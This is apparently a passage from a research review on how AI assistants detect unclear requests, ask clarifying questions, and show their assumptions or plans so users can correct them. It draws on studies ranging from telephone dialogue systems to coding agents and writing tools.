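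The importance scores also reflect the task, which is fixing bugs. Details of the error received a weight of 0.34, while the behaviour the user expected received about 0.11. This makes sense because an error message shows the agent where to look. But a model trained this way learns mainly to ask for evidence about the fault, rather than to find out what the user wants.

Requests outside programming usually have no tests to run. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use disagreement between models as a substitute. Several different models answer the same request, and the system groups answers with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the uncertainty is the entropy:

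E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If all the models agree, E is 0. If four out of five agree, E is 0.50 with natural logarithms, just above the 0.45 at which CLAIM counts a request as unclear. Models can disagree harmlessly, or agree on an answer to an incomplete request, so another model separately checks whether the request lacks anything essential. If the result of that check conflicts with the result based on E, a further model decides.

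For each possible question, the system simulates the user's reply, has all the models answer again and measures how far E falls. It chooses the question that reduces E the most. Yang and colleagues use the results to train a single model, which can then decide whether to ask without running the others.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards agents that make bookings or modify orders for asking questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a reward based on uncertainty raised a small model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% on a test of when to use a tool.

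A fall in uncertainty shows only that the models now agree with each other. If they share a wrong assumption, as the programs in Ana's case could, the request will look clear from the start. Models trained on similar text are especially likely to share assumptions about what is normal, so a user with unusual needs would probably benefit least.

### When the user has no answer yet

All these methods suppose that the user could answer the right question. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the neutral draft and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind, but the user doesn't know. After one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realise they want something restrained but still revealing. The manager in the Henderson example was in a similar position.

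DiscoverLLM trains models for this situation with a simulated user whose wishes form a tree. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", and then to "includes a cat". At first, the simulated user knows only the broad wishes and can't mention the others. It discovers a more specific wish when the assistant asks about it directly or produces something that satisfies it. Near misses can also help, as when an overly emotional draft shows someone what they don't want. The reward for each reply is:

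reward = number of newly discovered wishes − penalty for excessive length

The penalty is at most 1, so a long reply that uncovers two wishes still scores higher than a short one that uncovers none.

Models trained this way learned to alternate between offering several options and developing one of them. On creative writing, the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% for discovering what users wanted, compared with 39.0% when the model was only prompted to help them discover it. A similar prompt lowered Llama's score on a drawing task from 45.6% to 40.0%, because the model mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. The simulator is designed to make open questions fail, so this result demonstrates the problem more than it shows how often it occurs.

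Kim and colleagues also ran a study with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three models. Of the people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between DiscoverLLM and the untrained model is one person. DiscoverLLM's users were satisfied sooner, though, and some wrote that it seemed to know what they were thinking. Others found the options overwhelming or complained that it had removed an idea they only wanted to adjust.

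The simulated user's wishes exist before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only uncover them. A real person who hasn't made up their mind might adopt one of the assistant's options. They would be satisfied and the assistant would earn a high reward, but it would have helped decide what they wanted. Offering options that differ substantially reduces this risk, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their models' options were often too alike.

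### How people respond to questions

Apart from the chat records, Kikuta's edit requests and the 75 writers, the results so far come from simulated or scripted users, who answer every question they can and never lose patience. Real people are less reliable. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), Zou, Kanoulas and Liu had people find a product by answering a system's questions. Participants were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, and most found the system helpful. But 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were supposed to find.

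Errors like these make asking less valuable. In the earlier example, asking was worth 0.70 when the assistant was 50% sure. If 15% of answers are wrong, asking is worth 0.58, not far above the 0.50 for acting or waiting.

The quality of the question matters even more. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) tested this in web search by showing people questions of high, middling or low quality while they looked for information. Good questions helped them find relevant results and left them more satisfied. Middling and poor questions both did enough harm that people might have been better off with no question. Search users can scan a page of results and try again, so a question has to be good to be worth the interruption. Someone waiting for an agent to finish an hour's work may be more forgiving of a weaker question.

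In user studies for *Curiosity by Design* (2025), people strongly preferred a coding assistant that checked whether a request was vague and, if so, asked about it. Its questions came from a specially trained model, which wrote better ones than an ordinary model given a prompt, so the preference may not extend to assistants in general.

An assistant can also slow a conversation down without asking anything. *Better Slow than Sorry* (Inan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "positive friction" for deliberate delays that give people a chance to think about their goals and the system's response. An assistant can create this friction by asking a question, pausing or revealing an assumption. Revealing an assumption can serve as implicit confirmation. An agent cleaning up the customer file could say, "I'm assuming the newer record is the correct one", and carry on.

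Inan and colleagues found that adding this kind of friction improved task success in simulated conversations. A simulated user reads every line it receives, so the result doesn't show how often a person would notice a wrong assumption and object.

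## Do people correct a wrong interpretation when they see it?

The most direct evidence comes from telephone systems built around 2000. Their speech recognition was poor, so they had to repeat their interpretation back to callers. Researchers who recorded the calls could compare this with what callers had actually said and count how often callers objected to a mistake.

These systems could check a destination with explicit confirmation ("Did you say Boston?") or implicit confirmation ("Flying to Boston. On what day?"). Implicit confirmation saves time when the system is right, but when it is wrong, the caller has to correct the destination while the system is waiting for a date.

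### Booking a room by telephone

In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) studied RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. Study participants held 449 conversations with it. RoomLine used both kinds of confirmation and also sometimes mentioned details only in passing. For example, it might say that it had found three rooms on Monday afternoon and ask whether the caller wanted a small or a large one.

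| How RoomLine revealed what it had heard | Wrong values | Corrected at once | Right values | "Corrected" by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 279 | 250 (90%) | 1,159 | 0 |
| Implicit confirmation | 229 | 111 (48%) | 554 | 2 |
| Mention in passing | 457 | 138 (30%) | 2,725 | 11 |

In the earlier worked example, showing an assumption was worthwhile if users corrected more than about 36% of the wrong ones. Implicit confirmation would have met that threshold, but a mention in passing would not. However, RoomLine mostly used explicit confirmation when its speech recognition confidence was low and implicit confirmation when it was fairly high, and it never used implicit confirmation for some commands. Callers were therefore judging somewhat different values in each row, though this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

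Callers objected to only 13 of 4,438 right values (last column), far below the 5% rate of harmful corrections assumed in an earlier example. But they knew what day they had asked for. Someone looking at a technical choice they don't fully understand may be more likely to change a right answer.

When RoomLine asked callers to explicitly confirm a value that was right, 94% of replies contained a "yes" or something similar. When the value was wrong, only 72% contained a "no", and most of the other callers repeated the right value. With implicit confirmation, about 60% of replies contained neither word, whether the value was right or wrong. If it was right, the caller was usually answering the next question.

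RoomLine treated most replies to an implicit confirmation as agreement. Unless it detected an objection or a new value, it raised its confidence in the original value to 0.95. Callers had left about half of the wrong values uncorrected, so this rule could give wrong values very high confidence.

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, replaced such rules with a statistical model that learned from callers' replies. In the version in Bohus's thesis, the probability that a value is right is:

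P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · F))

F lists facts about the exchange, such as the system's initial confidence, the words in the reply and the pitch of the caller's voice. The weights α determine how much each fact counts. The model was much more accurate than the rules. Bohus and Rudnicky later found a small flaw in how they had selected the facts, but they believe the general result still holds.

### Correcting the mistakes that matter

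Bohus also looked at what happened to the 118 wrong values that callers didn't correct straight after an implicit confirmation. Some made no difference. If a caller needed any room on Friday morning, it didn't matter that RoomLine had recorded a request for a whiteboard.

Of the 118 mistakes, 61 interfered with the task, and callers corrected 47 of these later in the conversation. They corrected only two of the 57 harmless ones. Overall, 14 of the 229 wrong values (6%) interfered with the task and went uncorrected. A low correction rate can therefore mean that people are sensibly ignoring harmless mistakes, so a study should count important mistakes separately.

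Callers knew from their assigned scenarios what they needed from the booking, and they could still change a detail several turns later. The teacher buying aquarium tickets had neither advantage. Callers judged well which mistakes to ignore, but users of language models will probably do so only when they can tell what depends on an assumption.

### How people show that a system has misunderstood

If people often don't say "no", a system needs other signs that it has made a mistake. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) looked for such signs in 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. In one call, someone wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, but the system asked about Winsum, Utrecht and Zutphen. The caller kept repeating "Reuver", usually in a full sentence, after starting with just "From Eindhoven to Reuver".

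This was typical. Replies to an implicit confirmation averaged 3.2 words when the system was right and 7.1 when it was wrong. The table shows the other differences.

| Replies to implicit confirmation | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a "no" | 0% | 15% |
| Repeated earlier information | 2% | 61% |
| Used unusual word order ("To Amsterdam I want to travel") | 1% | 27% |
| Gave new information | 54% | 37% |

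The percentages in the last column are rough because only 29 of the implicit confirmations were wrong. With explicit confirmation, 57% of the replies to a mistake contained a "no".

Krahmer and colleagues also report that 92% of replies to a wrong implicit confirmation corrected something. This isn't comparable with RoomLine's 48%, because they left 44 exchanges out of this analysis, including those in which the caller accepted a mistake. Their data are more useful for learning how people object than for estimating how often they do.

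No single sign was enough, but a program that used all of them was right 97% of the time about whether the system had made a mistake. Always guessing that it hadn't would have been right 68% of the time. People had labelled these signs by hand, so a system working from its own speech recognition would do worse.

The timetable systems also made mistakes by assuming that callers wanted to travel today unless they said otherwise. Callers reacted to a wrong default in the same way as to a misheard word. This is the closest parallel in these older studies to an assistant filling a gap in a request. It suggests that people will object to a wrong guess about something they never mentioned, at least if they already know the answer.

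A language model should have less trouble than RoomLine recognising "I want to go to Reuver" as a correction, but it may still fail to use the correction properly. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested whether users can reliably correct a model within a four-turn conversation, and found that each model was unreliable in a different way.

People may also make fewer corrections when they type. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* describes a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which participants either read a conversational agent's words on a screen or heard a person speak them. They tried to clear up misunderstandings less often when they read the words on a screen, and even less often when they knew that a machine had produced them. However, a written assumption has the advantage over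 a spoken one that the user can reread it.

### Explanatory Debugging

A screen also lets people correct a system without explaining themselves in words. In Explanatory Debugging, the system explains each prediction and the user corrects it by editing the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested the idea in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball.

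For each message, EluciDebug displayed the words behind its prediction. Words in larger type were stronger evidence, and their colour showed which topic they supported. A chart compared the number of messages in the two folders, because the system also favoured the folder with more messages. Another panel listed every word the system used, with a bar for each topic. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar to change a word's importance. Arrows showed how each edit had changed the predictions, and an undo button reversed the edit.

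EluciDebug used a simple statistical method called naive Bayes. It multiplies the share of sorted messages in a folder by the probability of each word in the new message:

score(topic) = Pr(topic) × Pr(word₁ | topic) × Pr(word₂ | topic) × …

The topic with the higher score wins. The probability of each word is:

Pr(word | topic) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is how often the word has appeared in that topic's messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1. The sums cover all the words the system uses. The user changes p by dragging a bar.

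For example, suppose the system uses ten words that have appeared a total of 40 times in hockey messages, and two of those appearances are of "goalie". The probability for "goalie" is (1 + 2) / (10 + 40), or 6%. If the user raises its p from 1 to 8, the probability becomes (8 + 2) / (17 + 40), or about 18%. The edit changes the calculation directly, whereas an edit given to a language model as text may have no effect.

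Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make a system sort messages into hockey and baseball as accurately as possible. The system started with only ten sorted messages to learn from, along with 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty participants used the full prototype, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages. F1 measures how well the system sorted the messages.

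| Average result | With explanations | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | Not possible |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 if the system used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the system, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could edit the explanations achieved about twice as much with each action as people who couldn't. They didn't report a heavier workload, and they rated their version slightly more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6). They also readily rejected the system's reasoning, removing more than seven of its ten original words on average.

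Their score for understanding was 52% higher, but the test favoured them because only they had a list of important words to consult while answering how the system would classify some new messages and why. Most of their advantage came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, which the list would reveal.

Even with explanations, people mostly failed to learn that folder size affected the predictions. They scored 1.8 out of 8 on this part of the test, although the chart appeared with every message. This may be because they could edit the words directly but had no similar control for folder size. People may pay more attention to parts of a display that they can change.

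The fifth row of the table shows a risk of simplifying a system to make it explainable. EluciDebug started with ten words partly so that its explanations wouldn't overwhelm people. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only labelled messages did better than those with the editing tools, though never for the same number of actions. They did better because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. The editing tools seem to have drawn people away from labelling, and three participants labelled nothing.

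### Why callers let mistakes pass

EluciDebug's users spent half an hour with no task except correcting it, whereas RoomLine's callers were trying to get a room, and the system had often moved on to another question by the time they heard a mistake. Explicit confirmation worked so well on the telephone partly because callers could correct a mistake without having to think about another question at the same time.

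Corrections also took more effort on the telephone and were less likely to work. When one caller told RoomLine "no not Monday, Friday", the system transcribed it as "about Monday Thursday". In EluciDebug, people could immediately see what an edit had done and undo it if they didn't like the result. A typed correction to a language model falls in between, since the model receives the words accurately but the user may have to wait for a new answer to find out whether the correction helped.

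A caller heard "Monday" and knew immediately that it was wrong. In EluciDebug, people could easily see that a hockey message was in the baseball folder, but they needed the explanation to see which words had put it there. An assistant's users often need help seeing both the mistake and its cause, because neither is obvious from the answer.

Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Who's That Player?*, tested a newer form of implicit confirmation in which visibility was less of a problem. Sixteen people used a headset to watch reconstructed soccer plays and asked questions aloud. Such questions can be very incomplete. In a preliminary study, one viewer asked how a player's performance compared with another player's, Son's, but didn't say whether to compare goals, assists or passing. In the scene itself, the system marked the player, place, moment or statistic it had assumed the viewer meant.

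In some trials, Lee and colleagues had the system choose a plausible but less likely reading. Participants found most aspects of its interpretation easier to inspect than in a version that only spoke, but they tried to correct it in only 38% of these trials. They were especially reluctant when they had to describe precisely what they wanted, so Lee and colleagues attribute the low rate to the effort of correcting. They recommend pairing a visible interpretation with an easier way to change it. In the earlier example, the system could offer a short list of statistics to choose from.

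Effort may not be the whole explanation. The wrong readings were plausible, and little depended on the answers, so some participants may have been content to hear about assists instead of goals. RoomLine's callers treated the unwanted whiteboard much the same way. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to vary both how much a mistake matters and how hard it is to fix.

Sometimes people need to see the assistant act before they know what to correct. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't name a brand, and stepped in only when they saw it acting against their preference. A line reading "brand: any" might not have prompted them to step in.

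### Corrections in chat logs

Chat assistants rarely state how they have interpreted a request, so people usually have to work it out from the answer. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The models flagged a failure in about 63,000 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One of the most common patterns was the "silent mismatch", in which ChatGPT pursued a different goal from the user's, but its answer was plausible enough that neither mentioned the difference.

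Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures that drew no visible reaction. Most of the conversations contained only one message from the user, who might have spotted the problem and left, or fixed the answer without saying so. In longer conversations, that share fell to 50%. The labels are also uncertain. Two models agreed on 94% of them, but both could have misinterpreted what the user wanted in the same way.

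Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original messages. Failures fell from 42% to under 10%. Most were still invisible, but that means little because there was no user to reply to the new answers. The labels for individual problems are more useful. They show a silent assumption in 16% of the original answers and still in 10% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

People who continue a conversation react much more often. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand. In 30 of the 34 from WildChat, the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer. Feedback was mostly negative, and included users rephrasing their request, pointing out an error or asking for something missing. This is compatible with the findings on invisible failures, because someone who leaves after one answer can't give feedback in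 a second message.

Automatic labelling can also make users seem more passive than they are. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in the same conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback messages they had marked. The models that labelled the invisible failures were much stronger, but they may have missed some reactions too.

Some users correct far more than others. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used a language model to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in a sample of WildChat conversations up to July 2025. In the most skilled group, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% in the least skilled. The skilled users also had more failures overall, partly because they attempted harder tasks. The comparison is somewhat circular, however, because pushing back and refining answers counted towards a high skill rating. It also doesn't show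 that teaching people to use AI would make them better at noticing mistakes.

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found a similar pattern among Claude users. Those who kept refining an answer were four times as likely to point out missing context as those who didn't, and 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. But people seemed less critical when Claude produced finished-looking work, such as a document or program. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they gave more precise instructions for such work but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context. Some may have checked or tested the work outside the chat, where Anthropic couldn't see them do it.

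Developers who work with coding agents are much quicker to object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote much of it themselves.

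These developers were early adopters, and many could judge the code or see that it didn't run. Some of their objections were reports of ordinary bugs, so the 46% doesn't measure how often they corrected wrong assumptions. Even so, the contrast with the 3% suggests that developers do much of their correcting after the agent has done the work.

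## What changes when users can edit assumptions or plans before the work starts?

If an assistant lists its assumptions before it starts work, people can correct them earlier than the developers in SWE-chat did, and they can edit a line instead of writing an objection. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes what is probably the closest early test of whether this helps.

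In an initial study, 15 people analysed data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 messages they sent, 36 corrected an assumption that ChatGPT had made. People often had to work out the assumption from the code first, and replies averaged 24 lines of code. They also lost track of assumptions that had built up over a long conversation, and one person tried telling ChatGPT to "undo the last step".

### An experiment in which the AI always failed

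Kazemitabaar and colleagues then built three data-analysis assistants:

- The chat version listed its assumptions, then immediately wrote and ran code for the whole task. To change anything, the user had to write a prompt.
- Phasewise listed its assumptions about each relevant column of the data and about the result the user wanted. Once the user had edited these, it wrote a plan, which the user could also edit, and then the code.
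- Stepwise divided the task into small steps. For each step it listed a few assumptions and the actions that followed from them, waited for edits, ran the code and moved on.

The chat version also displayed its assumptions, so the experiment mainly tests whether it helps to pause and let people edit them. The two editable versions also let people change the code and ask questions in a side panel, which could have affected the results too. Edits were added as text to the prompt for the next part of the work, and sometimes they had no effect on the model's output.

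Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did six tasks, two with each assistant. One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. Without help, the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the ratings column, but a list of five products would still have looked like a proper answer. Every task contained two such problems. The researchers had run each task ten times on each assistant beforehand, and the AI failed every time.

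The researchers told participants that they were responsible for finding and fixing the AI's mistakes. When a participant said they had finished a task, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if a mistake remained.

| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints needed after declaring success | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Not completed within 15 minutes | 1 | 4 | 2 |
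| Average time for completed tasks | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

The differences in hints and time were not statistically significant, and too few attempts failed outright for a comparison. In 31 of the 108 attempts, people declared success when the answer still contained a mistake, although they knew it was their job to look for mistakes.

People needed a hint in 36% of attempts with chat and in 25% with the two editable versions combined. This suggests a benefit from editing, and a difference of that size would be useful if real, but 18 people are too few to establish it, and the uncompleted tasks favor chat. Counting both hints and uncompleted tasks as failures, people solved at least 22 of the 36 tasks without help when they used chat, and at least 24 with each of the editable versions.

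People's perceptions changed much more. With both editable versions, they felt more in control and found it easier to step in, fix mistakes and check the results. They did not find the tasks any easier or feel more successful at them. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that future work should measure actual control.

One participant said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical. When the list was fixed, they would "just go with it". EluciDebug's users likewise seemed to pay more attention to the parts they could change. But being able to edit the assumptions didn't clearly reduce the number of mistakes people missed.

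We also can't tell from the experiment how much friction these lists would cause in ordinary use. The AI was wrong every time, so nobody spent time checking a list that had nothing to correct.

### Why some people left the assumptions alone

Five of the 18 participants sometimes preferred to steer the AI by typing messages. One said they knew exactly how a message would affect the answer, but found it hard to see what editing an assumption would do. The participant who had become more critical of editable assumptions knew what they wanted the AI to consider, but the structured list made them worry about wording it neatly. In chat, they could leave the AI to figure it out.

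Changing a line could also undo edits the user had already made further down, because the system rewrote everything after that line. One participant discovered this only after losing an edit, and another dreaded rereading everything after each small change. The old version remained in a separate tab, but the user still had to redo the lost edits in the new one. Making a correction therefore includes checking what else it changed, and some people sensibly decided that a small fix wasn't worth the effort.

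The opposite problem arose when people edited something near the end. The system didn't update the assumptions above it, so even a list that was accurate at the start could stop matching the code and mislead anyone who relied on it later. One participant suggested that the system highlight the parts an edit has made invalid but leave them in place.

Participants often needed more facts before they could judge an assumption. In one task, which asked for popular Korean dramas with a single genre, some dramas had the genre "Unknown". One participant noticed this in the summary statistics that Phasewise displayed for each column and immediately changed the assumption. In both editable versions, people could also run a quick query on the data without disturbing the main task. All 18 participants did so at least once, 82 times in total, mostly to understand the data. But the extra facts also meant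 more reading, and people found Phasewise significantly more overwhelming than chat.

### When users already know the answer

Editing before the work starts seems to have helped more in a study where people could recognise a wrong line without looking anything up. In *NeuroSync*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for people who need a program but have little programming experience. Before it writes any code, NeuroSync draws a graph of the tasks the code will perform, with arrows showing how they depend on each other. A separate tree shows the user's goals.

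In the paper's example, a journalism student called Kelly asks for a program that collects media articles. The graph includes an unwanted content safety check and leaves out the different levels of heading she wants. She deletes the safety check, adds a task for the headings and confirms the graph. NeuroSync then describes the corrected graph in words and gives the description to the main model along with her request.

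A small model predicts the graph before any code exists. To train it, Zhang and colleagues had a large model write code for simulated requests, extracted the tasks from that code, and trained the small model to produce the same tasks from the request alone. The small model's wording closely matched the extracted tasks, but the team didn't directly test whether its graphs were right. This matters less than it would for a display that only reports, because the main model receives the confirmed graph as an instruction.

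Twelve postgraduate students each made two programs, one with NeuroSync and one with an ordinary chat assistant. One program retrieved the contents of a web article, and the other transcribed speech and picked out keywords. With NeuroSync, they finished in 13.9 minutes on average, compared with 23.8 minutes with chat, and called the model an average of 1.3 times instead of 3.9. They also rated the mental workload about a third lower with NeuroSync.

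When participants thought a program was complete, an experimenter checked it and told them if it needed more work. So the times, unlike the ratings, partly measure correctness, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how good the final programs were. The speed is more impressive given that NeuroSync took 10 to 15 seconds to create or update a graph.

The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from editing. Zhang and colleagues left out a read-only version of the graph because they had designed the display and the editing to work together. Seeing the graph might have been enough to remind people of requirements they had forgotten to mention, which they could then have typed into the chat. Such reminders were probably more useful in this study because the researchers had given participants some of the task's background aloud, partly to keep them from pasting all the requirements into the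 chat.

NeuroSync saved so much time, when Stepwise and Phasewise saved none, partly because its graph gave users something they could check. Most of them couldn't read Python, whereas the participants in the data-analysis experiment could, so those participants had a good way to check the AI's work even in the chat version. The mistakes were also different. Someone who wants headings can see that a graph has no task for them, just as RoomLine's callers could hear that Monday was wrong, but a user wouldn't know in advance that a catalogue files Nivea products under several brand names. An editable list is most useful for assumptions about what the user wants, and less useful for assumptions about the world that the user would have to investigate.

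Writing is a good test of this because it depends so much on what the writer wants. In *IntentFlow*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 papers on helping people communicate their intent to generative AI, and found that only six included a feature that showed users the system's interpretation. They then built a writing assistant that lets users edit its model of their intent. It turns a request for a short article on photosynthesis into an overall goal, a list of requirements and a set of controls, such as a slider for length or tags for tone. Users can pin the items they want to keep. When they point at a requirement, the system highlights the sentences that reflect it.

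When the user changes an item, IntentFlow writes the next draft from all the current goals, requirements and settings. Twelve people each spent 20 minutes writing a social media post about a scientific concept and 20 minutes writing a job application email, one with IntentFlow and the other with a chat assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o. Afterwards they labelled the purpose of each message they had typed. The table gives the average number of actions per person.

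| Action | Chat | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: repeat a wish that the assistant had got wrong | 4.33 | 0.50 |
| Adjust: change the degree or detail of a wish | 1.17 | 4.50 |
| Add a new wish | 4.42 | 3.75 |
| Delete a wish | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Return to an earlier draft | 3.42 | 0.92 |

The large difference in the first row may not mean that people had to repeat themselves less often with IntentFlow, because the labels make the two systems hard to compare. IntentFlow automatically recorded any slider movement as an adjustment. If the assistant ignored a request for a short article, a person who then moved the length slider would have been counted as adjusting, while someone who typed "I said short" into the chat would have been counted as correcting. Together, the two categories total 5.0 for IntentFlow and 5.5 for chat.

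The figure in the last row, which doesn't depend on these labels, fell by almost three-quarters. With chat, one participant would ask for a change to one part, see the whole draft change, and go back to try the same request again. With IntentFlow, people more often went back because they had tried several settings and liked an earlier result.

The persistent list may explain much of this. IntentFlow in effect keeps rewriting the complete instruction, which avoids the trouble that models in Laban and colleagues' study had when instructions arrived in pieces. If so, an assistant could get part of the benefit by keeping such a list without showing it to the user, but then the user couldn't spot mistakes in it.

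People rated IntentFlow higher on all 11 questions about their experience, including the quality of the draft and how well it matched their intent. They also reported about a fifth less workload. But only the people who had just written the drafts judged them, so the study is good evidence that people felt in control but weaker evidence that the texts improved. Much of the editing also came after a first draft. Most commonly, people made a series of adjustments, checking how the text reflected their wishes as they went.

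### Intent displays in chatbots and image generators

An assistant can show its interpretation even earlier, while the user is still typing. *Designing and Evaluating In-Situ Assistive Features to Anticipate Text-Based Responses* (Foo, Aslan and Mayer, 2025) describes trying this with two simple chatbots, one for booking a restaurant table and one for talking about emotions. A label above the text box named the intent the chatbot had detected, and the display highlighted the keywords it had recognised. Tips below the box explained what kind of answer to give. A second copy of the chatbot processed the unsent message so that the display wouldn't disturb the actual conversation.

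Users couldn't edit the label, so they had to correct a wrong interpretation by rewording the message before sending it. Three of the 30 participants clicked on the label because they expected it to do something.

Participants also tried versions of both chatbots that offered ready-made replies to choose from. Most said the live display changed how they communicated (90% with the booking chatbot and 80% with the other), and one reported getting fewer wrong answers. But participants gave the ready-made replies higher average scores on all seven measures, including trust, usefulness and ease of use. The difference was significant for every measure except engagement.

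Typing a message and watching a display is more work than clicking a button, so the ratings are understandable. But they don't show which design served people better, and Foo and colleagues didn't measure whether either design left people with the booking or the conversation they wanted. One participant said the ready-made replies led them to choose options that didn't apply to them, which means they confirmed a wrong assumption. With the live display, someone who rewords a message until the chatbot recognises it may have corrected a misunderstanding, or may have settled for something the chatbot can handle.

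Image generators have to make far more assumptions than a booking chatbot, because even a detailed prompt leaves most of the picture undecided. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) represents these assumptions as a "belief graph". If someone asks for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph contains the breakfast, the table, and things the user didn't mention. It might give a 35% probability that the picture includes a fork, and a 9% probability that the breakfast is American.

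Each item also has an importance score from 0 to 1. One version of the agent uses both numbers to decide what to ask about:

score = importance × entropy

CLAIM used entropy to measure uncertainty. Suppose the agent considers four cuisines equally likely and four kinds of wood equally likely. The entropy is 1.39 for both. If cuisine has an importance of 0.9 and wood has 0.2, their scores are 1.25 and 0.28, so the agent asks about the cuisine. This resembles Horvitz's rule, but it leaves out the burden of the question, so it ranks the questions without indicating when to stop asking. It also assumes that everyone cares about the same things, whereas a furniture maker who wanted a picture for an advertisement would care more about the wood.

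When the user edits the graph or answers a question, a language model rewrites the prompt to include the new information. The system then builds a new graph from that prompt and sends the prompt to a separate image model. Hahn and colleagues point out that the graph describes the agent's beliefs about the prompt, and doesn't match the range of pictures the image model would produce. If a user marks "fork" as certain, the prompt will presumably mention it, but the image model could still leave the fork out.

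The reported gains are large, but they come from a simulated user who had a particular picture in mind and answered 15 questions about it. On a set of artistic images, an automatic measure of the result's match to a detailed description rose from 0.35 with no questions to 0.96 with the best agent. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the system without questions never received the extra details. The best agent wrote its questions from the conversation history and a list of principles, without using the belief graph. An agent that did use the graph scored 0.86, partly because it relied too heavily on the importance scores.

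Hahn and colleagues asked 143 people who regularly generate images whether a graph of the items in the picture would help them. About 88% thought it could, including 35% who chose only "could help" and just over half who thought it was likely or very likely to help. Because these people were judging a proposed feature, their answers show interest in an editable intent model, but not whether people would find a mistake in one.

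### Approving a plan

Coding agents offer plan modes in the hope that people will catch mistakes by reading a plan before they approve it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with 248 people and a much wider range of everyday tasks than the studies above, including paying a credit card bill, arranging a television repair and booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, and acted in a simulation.

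In one condition, the agent planned and acted alone. In the others, people could edit its plan, supervise its actions, or do both. They edited the plan as text, by changing, adding, deleting or splitting steps. The agent then turned each main step into a single action, such as creating an alarm, and filled in the details from the text, so an edit worked only if the model interpreted it correctly. People who supervised the actions could make corrections more directly, by choosing an action and filling in its details themselves.

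Three of the six tasks came with a correct plan and three with an imperfect one. This lets the study look at cases where the user should leave the plan alone, which the experiment with Stepwise and Phasewise couldn't do. Experts rated every plan from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and scored the answer like this:

calibrated trust = 1 if the user trusts a plan rated 5, or distrusts a plan rated below 5; otherwise 0

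Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, so the agent could perform better, but it did not improve their trust scores. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people think critically, as debugging does. They suggest that the plans were plausible enough to mislead people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

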